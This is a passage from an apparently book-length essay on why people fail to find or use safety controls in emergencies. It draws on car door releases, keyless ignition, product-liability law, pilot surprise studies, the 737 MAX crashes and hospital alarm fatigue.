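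This count is more reliable than the count of complaints about Tesla's lever, because when a child dies in a trunk, the police investigate and newspapers report it whether or not anyone files a complaint. The absence of deaths is also unlikely to be due to chance. At the earlier rate of nine incidents in 12 years, there would have been about 15 in the next 20 years. If on average half the cars on the road had a release during that time, seven or eight of those incidents would have been in cars with one. Folding rear seats and parents' awareness of the 1998 deaths may also have helped, but the releases probably explain much of the difference.

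The 2022 Model 3 had to have a release inside its trunk that a person could easily see in the dark, but no federal standard required a visible release beside any of its seats.

### A stop button with a hidden rule

People can also find a control easily and still not know how to work it. On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving a borrowed Lexus ES 350 near San Diego when it accelerated out of control. His wife, daughter and brother-in-law were with him. His brother-in-law called 911 and said the accelerator was stuck and the brakes were not working. The car was travelling at more than 100 miles an hour when it crashed, and all four died.

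Investigators concluded that a floor mat had probably trapped the accelerator pedal. The dealer had fitted a mat meant for a different Lexus model. The brakes showed signs of long, heavy use, so Saylor had evidently tried to stop the car.

The car had a button in place of an ignition key. A single press started the engine or, when the car was parked, turned it off. When the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button down for about three seconds to turn the engine off. NHTSA's investigators noted that nothing on the dashboard explained this. Nobody knows whether Saylor pressed the button. If he pressed it briefly, as people do with most buttons, the engine would have kept running and he might reasonably have concluded that the button did not work.

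The emergency call lasted close to a minute, so the driver had the three seconds he needed. He may not have known how the control worked, and he had little reason to look it up in a car on loan. Users would have the same difficulty with an AI agent that stops only when the command is worded in one exact way.

Another customer had borrowed the same car a few days earlier, and its pedal had stuck too. He slowed down with the brakes, shifted into neutral and stopped safely. A driver could therefore survive the fault by using another control, but we can't tell from one case how many drivers would think of neutral in time.

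Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, had a sensible reason for the delay. Without it, a driver or passenger who knocked the button at speed could switch off the engine, and the driver would lose power assistance for the steering and, before long, for the brakes. Requiring a longer press prevents some accidental shutdowns but makes a deliberate one harder for anyone who doesn't know to hold the button down.

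Some designs reduce that conflict. In later Toyotas, the driver can hold the button or press it three times quickly, and a driver who thinks the first press failed may well press again. Toyota also introduced software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together. Saylor would not have needed to know about this feature, because he was already braking.

In 2011 SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J2948, a voluntary recommended practice for keyless ignition that covered how to stop the engine in an emergency. That December, NHTSA proposed a binding rule under which holding the ignition button for half a second would stop the engine of a moving car. It argued that drivers would benefit from buttons that worked the same way in every car. More than a decade later, the proposal had not become a rule.

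### When the law accepts a warning

American courts have to decide whether a manufacturer that warned people about a danger should also have changed the product's design to remove it. Many look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, set out its view of the law. The Restatement binds a court only if that court or its state adopts it.

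Under section 2, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". An owner may therefore lose a claim about the manual because its instructions were clear but still win one about the design.

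Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of the risk. The Institute explained that a warning may not reach users, who may also be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow it. If no safer design is reasonably possible, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

This changed the Institute's earlier position. In comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), it wrote that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". Under the same comment, a product that was safe for people who followed the warning was not defective.

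The Supreme Court of Texas chose between these positions in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. But competitors were already using a stronger design for the tyre's inner edge, which Martinez argued would have prevented the explosion. The court followed comment l and upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, although some judges dissented.

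There are good arguments for giving warnings more weight. Every product has some risk that another change could reduce, and a jury that has just seen a terrible injury may underestimate the change's cost or the dangers it would add. A more obvious door release might save somebody in a burning car but could also let a child open a door on the motorway. Manufacturers can fairly ask adults to take some care, particularly when the warning is on the product and the adult does the job for a living, as Martinez did.

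These arguments are weaker when the information is only in a manual. Martinez had the label in front of him, but a Tesla passenger may never have had the instructions.

Tesla already faces lawsuits over its doors. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probes Tesla Model 3 Emergency Door Release* (2025) describes one over a Model S crash in Wisconsin that killed five people, and others from the families of two students who died in a Cybertruck crash in California. The plaintiffs allege that the design of the doors trapped people inside in both crashes.

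Under the Restatement's approach, plaintiffs in such cases would have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a labelled lever, a release in every door, or a single handle that works the latch electrically at first and mechanically when pulled harder. China's standard helps them argue that a visible mechanical release is practical. Tesla's chief designer told Bloomberg in September 2025 that the company was working on new handles, but American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the better release would have changed the outcome, which is difficult if the people inside may have been unconscious after the impact.

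## Why trained and informed people fail to recall a control in an emergency

Kevin Clouse had never learned where his car's emergency door release was. But some airline pilots fail to use the right control in an emergency even though they learn where every emergency control is and practise with the important ones in simulators throughout their careers.

### Pilots who expect the emergency and pilots who don't

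In a 2013 study, NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined how well emergency training carries over to real emergencies. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them three events that airlines must train for: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events in the form used in training, and also in forms and at times they had no reason to expect.

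*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of emergencies but often struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar ones. The researchers' explanation was that pilots in a standard drill already know what is about to go wrong. The drill therefore gives them practice in responding to an emergency but very little in recognising one.

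*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) checked how surprised the pilots were, which the previous study did not. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from stalls. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. Each pilot then went through the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the surprise stall, the experimenters told the pilot that a different study, about disorientation, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked him to rate how sick he felt.

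| Step in the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when warned (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Push the nose down before correcting the roll | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough, for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots completed fewer steps and the other 6 completed the same number. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay came from a question about sickness, which took their eyes off their instruments.

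Every pilot recovered without a dangerous loss of height. The warned pilots' results show that the short practice session had not made them fully proficient, and Landman and colleagues accepted that better-trained pilots might resist surprise. Still, these pilots had rehearsed the procedure in the same session. They did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise stall, so it seems that people can fail to recall a procedure without being especially frightened.

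### Narrowed attention

Fear can also narrow people's attention. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people take in fewer cues as they become more aroused, and that they lose the ones at the edge of the task first. Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested this in 1971 by putting volunteers in a pressure chamber and telling them they were going on a simulated 60-foot dive, though the pressure never changed. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group on a task in the centre of their vision, but they missed more of the lights at the edge.

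Some similar evidence comes from a simulator study of pilots, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Pilots who were more severely startled responded more slowly to sounds in a secondary task. This relationship did not appear when the researchers compared scenarios, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload.

A driver whose door button has stopped working will probably concentrate on the button and may not notice a release lever in plain view a few inches away.

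### Memory under stress

Under stress, noradrenaline and related chemicals act on the body within seconds, and the hormone cortisol builds up over the following minutes. Experiments on rats in the 1990s showed that together they can make it harder to retrieve a memory that is still there.

In a typical human experiment, by Boehringer and colleagues, 51 young men learned 30 nouns. About two hours later, those who had just taken a stress test, speaking and doing arithmetic in front of a panel, recalled fewer nouns than the others. *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*, a systematic review, covers this and 24 other experiments. Stress impaired memory in 16 of the 25, improved it in two and made no difference in seven. In some of the 16, the effect appeared only in participants identified afterwards as strong responders to stress, which is weaker evidence. Wolf and Kluge (2017), in *Retrieval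 practice protects memory against acute stress*, suggested that the experiments that found no effect may have used milder stress or unsuitable material.

Timing is a bigger problem in applying this research to emergencies. Cortisol in these experiments peaks around 15 to 25 minutes after the stress begins, and researchers usually test memory around then, but a driver in a burning car has only a minute or two to get out. The hormone research is therefore more relevant to long emergencies, such as a slow leak at a chemical plant, than to short ones.

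Stress may also slow recall without blocking it. In *The dynamic interplay between acute psychosocial stress, emotion and autobiographical memory*, Sheldon, Chu and colleagues (2018) found that stressed people took longer to retrieve events from their own lives. A similar delay in remembering a safety control could be fatal in a fire.

Stress may impair recognition as well as recall. *Glucocorticoid-induced enhancement of extinction*, a review of research on stress hormones, describes animal studies in which stress or the hormones impaired recognition. A label beside a control should still help, but designers can't assume that it will help frightened people as much as calm ones.

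### Habit and the way out of a burning building

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, in which a person chooses an action for its result, from habit, in which a familiar situation triggers a familiar action. Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf reported in 2009 and 2010 that stress shifts people towards habit. Their volunteers learned which action earned which food, then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Unstressed volunteers mostly stopped choosing the action that earned that food, but stressed volunteers kept choosing it.

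Later studies have not clearly supported the claim that stress favours habits over goal-directed behaviour. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments exactly in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* Even their unstressed volunteers kept working for food they no longer wanted, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. However, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports brain recordings that fit the claim. Under stress, signals representing the result of an action grew weaker and those representing the action itself grew stronger.

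*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* reports two further experiments in which volunteers had to override a practised response. Stress did not make them more likely to fall back on it, but the old response interfered substantially with the new one in both the stressed and unstressed groups. This interference may matter more for the design of controls than the dispute about stress. Somebody who has opened a car door with a button thousands of times is likely to press the button again, whether frightened or not.

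Fires show a similar pattern on a larger scale. The British psychologist Jonathan Sime studied statements from survivors of the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, where about 50 people died. In one of its bars, visitors tended to head for the entrance they had come in by, while staff, who knew the building, were more likely to use the fire exit. People also moved towards their families. Sime concluded that people in danger go towards what is familiar, rather than running blindly for the nearest way out, as is commonly believed.

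On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks ignited foam on the walls of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, and 100 people died. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that investigated the fire, estimated that about two-thirds of the people inside tried to leave by the main entrance. The club had three other exits. The crush blocked the main entrance in less than two minutes.

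Habit was not the only reason people in the Station fire headed for the main entrance. The exit by the stage was next to the fire and soon became unusable, and customers had little reason to know about the one through the kitchen. People also follow a crowd, and the crowd was going to the main entrance. So we can't tell from the Station fire how many people knew of another exit and failed to think of it. Sime's comparison of staff with visitors is better evidence on that point, although the staff may also have been standing closer to the fire exit.

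### Skills that fade

People also forget what they don't practise. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of studies of skill loss. After more than a year without practice, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training (a drop of 1.4 standard deviations). People lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) found that 16 airline pilots who normally relied on automation had mostly kept their hand-flying skills, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

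Most emergency controls are physically simple, but a person who remembers how to pull a lever or flip a switch may still fail to realise that it is time to do so.

### The 737 MAX's cutout switches

One such control on the Boeing 737 is a pair of switches beside the throttles, labelled STAB TRIM CUTOUT. They disconnect the electric motor that trims the aircraft, which means tilting the stabiliser (the small horizontal wing at the tail) to raise or lower the nose. If the motor runs when it shouldn't, the pilots have to set the switches to CUTOUT from memory and then trim with a hand wheel.

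Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. It automatically trimmed the nose down when a single sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

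On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali for Jakarta with a sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight. Other alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. Then MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain set the switches to CUTOUT. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight and the crew flew to Jakarta using the hand wheel.

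This crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, even though the captain had talked to an engineer before the flight about the faults and the sensor replacement, and the off-duty pilot was free to watch. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not the shaking column, the unwanted trimming or his use of the switches. He also put the switches back to normal, which removed another clue.

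The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The first officer told the captain that the speed readings disagreed, and the captain later asked him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not do them, and more than a minute later he asked what they were. He then could not at first find the written checklist, although it was listed on the second line of the index on the handbook's cover. He began to read it aloud nearly four minutes after the captain's request.

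Meanwhile, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and each time the captain trimmed it back up. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and about a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Both pilots had more than 5,000 hours of flying experience, though the first officer's training records showed earlier trouble picking the right checklist. They never identified the fault as a runaway stabiliser, so nothing prompted them to think of the switches that were the remedy for it. The most obvious alerts suggested a different problem, and the pilots spent their time on the checklist for that.

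### What Boeing assumed

Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. It also assumed that they would readily recognise unwanted trimming, correct it at once and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure.

The pilots on 28 October pulled back on the column within two or three seconds of the first push, so in one sense they met Boeing's assumption that a crew would respond within three seconds. But reacting to a heavy column is much easier than working out why it is heavy, and that took them more than 70 times as long as Boeing had allowed.

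The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in the inquiries into the 737 MAX crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises how Boeing tested its assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that would have triggered MCAS, so the test pilots had no shaking column or disagreeing instruments to distract them. They were in much the same position as pilots in a standard training drill, who know which problem to expect.

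Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it counted on a prompt response. It therefore did not have to do the more rigorous analysis that the higher categories require, and that analysis might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. The company in the earlier tank example made the same mistake with its manual valve.

Boeing's assumptions followed the FAA's guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB therefore wanted the FAA to apply the board's recommendations to other manufacturers' aircraft too, and to develop proper methods for testing how pilots respond. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that neither crew had behaved as Boeing and the FAA expected.

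### A crew that did use the switches

By the time of the second crash, pilots had much better information. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the 737 MAX's flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed pilots to set the switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor failed almost immediately. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew recalled and discussed the cutout switches, located them and used them roughly 35 seconds after the first push.

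But they had not first trimmed the nose fully back up. With the motor disconnected, the aircraft was still trimmed to dive, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold it level. They could now trim only with the hand wheel. The aircraft was flying very fast by then, and the force of the air on the tail can make the wheel extremely hard to turn. The first officer tried it and said it was not working.

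About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had switched the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

The FAA's revised procedure mentioned only in a note, not as a step, that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the load before cutting out the motor. The switches disconnected the pilots' own electric trim along with the faulty automatic trim, so using them removed the easiest means of recovery. A reminder about the switches would not have helped this crew, who needed a clearer procedure or a control that stopped MCAS without disabling the motor.

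### Whether training solves the problem

One could fairly argue that these accidents show the effects of poor training. Nobody had taught the Lion Air pilots about MCAS, and the drills in Casner's experiment failed because they were predictable. Better drills exist, and good evidence supports some of them.

One way to improve training is to have people retrieve a procedure from memory instead of rereading it. In a 2016 study by Amy Smith and colleagues, 120 students learned sets of 30 words and 30 pictures, either by studying them repeatedly or by testing themselves. Among those who had only studied, stressed students recalled about seven items from each set the next day, while unstressed students recalled nearly nine. Students who had tested themselves recalled ten or eleven, whether or not they were stressed.

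Varying the drill can also help. Casner advised trainers to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise". In a later simulator experiment, pilots trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with an unexpected problem than pilots trained in the usual predictable way. The improvement came from practice in working out what was wrong, which a fixed drill does not provide.

People also have to repeat the drill often. In a 2019 trial by Anderson and colleagues, 167 hospital staff practised cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. Most of the benefit was lost at the three-month interval, even though these were health workers with a professional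 reason to remember.

Even frequent, varied drills can't cover every emergency. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argued that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They wanted pilots to learn to adapt as well as to follow procedures.

Airlines can require pilots to attend training and schools can hold fire drills, but a company that sells cars or software cannot require its customers to practise. A carmaker might persuade a buyer to try the emergency release once, when collecting the car, but the buyer would probably need reminding within months. The sales staff would never meet the passengers, friends who borrow the car or anyone who buys it second-hand. Surprise drills have the best evidence behind them, but no carmaker would cut the power to a customer's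 doors to run one.

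## How too many alarms make people miss the one that matters

People who have forgotten about a safety control may still use it if something, often an alarm, prompts them at the right moment. A nurse doesn't have to remember to check whether a patient is still breathing, because the monitor beeps if the patient stops. But an alarm helps only if the person notices and believes it, and every other alarm or notice nearby competes for their attention. The Lion Air pilots had several warnings at once and spent their time on the ones that led them away from the cutout switches.

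Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In 2010 a patient at an American medical centre died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*).

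### What counts as alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue means that people respond to alarms more slowly, or less often, after hearing many that needed no action. Some of this is probably habituation, an involuntary weakening of the response to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains in the same way. Some of it may also be deliberate. A nurse who found nothing wrong after the last 20 alarms may choose to finish giving another patient's medicine before checking the next one.

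A nurse with alarm fatigue has a working alarm and knows what it means and what to do about it, so explaining it again is unlikely to help much. This is a different problem from a missing or hidden control, such as the door release that Kevin Clouse had no label to help him find.

Some alarms that need no action are false. A patient brushing his teeth, for example, can disturb the electrodes enough to produce a trace that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. The rest are accurate, as when a patient's heart rate crosses the limit but drops back a few seconds later.

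For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed patients' rooms at a children's hospital to measure how many alarms were false and how many were correct but needed no action. On a general ward, 38.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were correct, but only 1.0% needed any action. In intensive care, the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%. So even if engineers eliminated every false alarm on the ward, only about one in 39 of the remaining alarms would need action. Most technical remedies nevertheless target false alarms, according to *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 publications.

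### Why a good alarm is usually wrong about a rare danger

Suppose that a monitor checks for a danger that is present in 1% of checks. The alarm catches 99% of dangers, and it also sounds in 10% of safe checks. In 10,000 checks, the danger is present 100 times and the alarm catches it 99 times. The other 9,900 checks are safe, but the alarm sounds in 990 of them. That makes 1,089 alarms, of which only 99, or about 9%, are real:

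P(danger | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

The figure is much lower than many people expect from an alarm that catches 99% of dangers, because safe checks outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. Even a modest false alarm rate therefore produces far more false alarms than there are dangers to catch. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

| Checks in which danger is present | Dangers that set off the alarm | Safe checks that set off the alarm | Alarms that are real |
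|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10% | 1% |

Cutting false alarms makes an alarm much more believable, while catching the last 1% of dangers makes almost no difference. The last row may be the most awkward for designers, because if other safety measures make the danger ten times rarer, the same alarm becomes much less believable.

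### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested whether people adjust their responses to an alarm's reliability. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

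Psychologists call it probability matching when people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real. It is an odd strategy. If three-quarters of the alarms are real and nobody can tell which, a person who answers 75% of them at random misses about a quarter of the real emergencies and still wastes time on false ones. If one of these alarms is worth checking, they all are, as long as the person has time.

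The alarm in the table's first row sounds for 99 of 100 dangers, but people who match would answer only 9% of its alarms and so respond to about nine of those dangers. If the designer made the alarm less sensitive, so that it caught 90% of dangers and sounded in 1% of safe checks, about 48% of its alarms would be real. People who match would then respond to about 43 of the 100 dangers, nearly five times as many.

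The students never faced an alarm that was right less than 25% of the time, so we can only guess how they would respond to one that is right 9% of the time. They also had less at stake than a nurse does, and a nurse can often get clues about an alarm from its sound or from the patient.

### A month in intensive care

Drew's team recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two beds for 12 hours would hear about 187 alarms, and spending one minute on each would take more than three hours.

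Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of all the alarms, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

The true alarms were seldom urgent. The monitors signalled ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, 3,861 times, and 502 of those alarms were true. One patient, whose implanted device stopped each episode, accounted for 334 of the true alarms. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment under the guidelines, and all 12 were life-threatening.

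Those 12 alarms also show the difficulty with an obvious remedy, making the monitor wait before it sounds. A ten-second wait would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms. A 30-second wait would have removed more, but patients in real danger would have spent half a minute in cardiac arrest before anybody was alerted. Drew and colleagues rejected the 30-second wait as too extreme.

### Slower responses after more alarms

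Bonafide's cameras recorded 36 nurses over 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers counted how many alarms needing no action had sounded for the same patient in the previous two hours. They also measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through the door or window. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

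| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Unlike the model, the raw times on the ward show that the slowest responses were far slower for the noisiest patients than for the quietest. The median response was no slower for the noisiest patients (8.3 minutes, against 9.8 for the quietest). But nurses had responded to three-quarters of the quietest patients' alarms within 18 minutes, and took 58 minutes to reach the same share for the noisiest. They seem to have disregarded some alarms. The noisiest group had only 58 alarms, though, so a few patients could have greatly affected the result.

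The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse might be slow to reach a patient whose monitor alarms often because she is busy with another patient. Bonafide and colleagues concluded only that their findings were consistent with alarm fatigue.

### Deaths involving alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, reports that 80 of these ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) adds that a Food and Drug Administration database listed more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* gives the exact number as 566, but over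 five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010.

The two counts can't be added together, because some deaths may appear in both. Each is probably too low, since hospitals are known to under-report such events. But "alarm-related" covers more than fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* also lists problems such as alarms that sound alike and default settings that nobody has changed. The counts show that people die when alarms fail to bring help, but not how many would have lived if there had been fewer alarms.

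### Attempts to cut the number of alarms

Nurses can stop many unnecessary alarms by changing the monitor's settings, but these are also controls that someone has to use, and staff often leave them alone. One patient in Drew's study had a lasting irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, about half for the heart rate and half for the irregular rhythm, and nobody adjusted the settings for either. The monitors also had a mode for patients with pacemakers that prevents some false alarms, but staff had switched it on for only a third of those patients.

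*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual on managing alarms. More than half still got an ineffective response, such as a nurse silencing the alarm without finding out the cause. Training and new default settings did not reduce alarm fatigue in a pilot project by Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), described in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*.

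Reminders look more promising. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and cancelled unnecessary alarms more often than a control group. Drew's team wanted the monitor itself to detect that a patient's heart rate averaged 135 and offer to raise the alarm limit. That offer would be another interruption, but probably a worthwhile one, because it could have prevented about 100 alarms an hour for this patient.

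In a trial at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, staff on four wards reviewed the noisiest patients' alarms at a daily safety meeting, while staff on four other wards did not. Alarms for the children they discussed fell by 97 a day more than alarms for other children. The total for the wards did not fall significantly, because staff discussed fewer than one child per ward per day and new noisy patients kept arriving. The hospital's emergency team was called 26 times to children who had been discussed, but the researchers found that none of those calls resulted from the changes.

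It is still uncertain how well such efforts work. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies, most of which reported fewer unnecessary alarms or less fatigue. In one, adjusting the alarm limits cut unnecessary alarms by 43%, but in another, alarms increased after staff tailored the settings to each patient. The studies rarely measured patient outcomes, and none was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) could not establish that combining several measures works better than using one, or that the improvements last.

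One recent trial did measure harm to patients. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up from a bed or chair. They randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to use fewer of these alarms or none. The hospitals had decided beforehand that they could accept up to two extra falls per 1,000 days of bed use, given the cost and disturbance of the alarms.

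Wards that cut back had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days than under their usual practice, with an upper confidence limit just inside the margin of two more falls. Wards told to stop had an estimated 0.90 more falls, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Staff did not always comply, and the wards told to stop used no alarms in only 29 of 45 monthly observations. Patients on those wards reported that their sleep was disturbed less.

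The result suggests that many of these alarms did little good, but it doesn't show that fewer alarms made nurses more alert, since falls did not decrease. The alarms may have come too late to help. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses outside the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond, and a patient can fall in much less time.

### Whether alarm overload harms patients

Even if nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms, patients may not suffer for it. Nurses may be slow only when they have good reason to think nothing is wrong.

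The best support for this view comes from a larger video study by Bonafide's team, covering 38 nurses and 100 children. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses responded to the alarms that needed action in less than a minute on average. The hospital took this to mean that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

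*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to acknowledge less severe ones. The study estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay the response to a severe alarm by less than a second and to a less severe one by about 21 seconds. However, acknowledging an alarm does not mean treating the patient, and the researchers could not tell which alarms were real.

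*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on exactly how it increases with the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer, although a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

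These findings are good evidence against the idea that nurses become equally likely to ignore every alarm. They are much weaker evidence that overload is harmless, because fatal mistakes are rare and the studies are small. Even if nurses had missed none of the 50 important alarms in Philadelphia, the true rate of missed alarms could have been as high as about 6%. An average response time of under a minute could also include one or two long delays. Predicting which alarms matter also fails in the case investigators described in 2010, where the important alarms did not stand out to anybody.

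It is reasonable to believe that alarm overload sometimes kills patients, but nobody knows how often. A hospital that halves its alarms can't assume it has saved lives, because it may have silenced some useful alarms along with the useless ones, so it needs to track what happens to patients as well as the number of alarms.

The Philadelphia nurses also knew the children, had clinical training and could look through the door to check. Someone facing a browser warning, an app's permission request or an AI agent's request to approve its next action usually has far less information to judge by.

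## Software permissions and settings that users overlook

A company whose phone app uses location data can show users a prompt that requires them to allow or refuse access. It can also provide a setting that users can change if they find it in a menu. The company must also choose a default, which applies if the user does nothing.

Prompts, settings and defaults differ in how much a user has to know and do. A prompt works like the recorded voice that asks a silent 999 caller to press 55. The user doesn't have to know about it beforehand or look for it, but she does have to read and understand it. To use a setting, she has to know or guess that it exists, remember it and find it. A default works without any action from her, so it works just as well for someone who has never heard of it.

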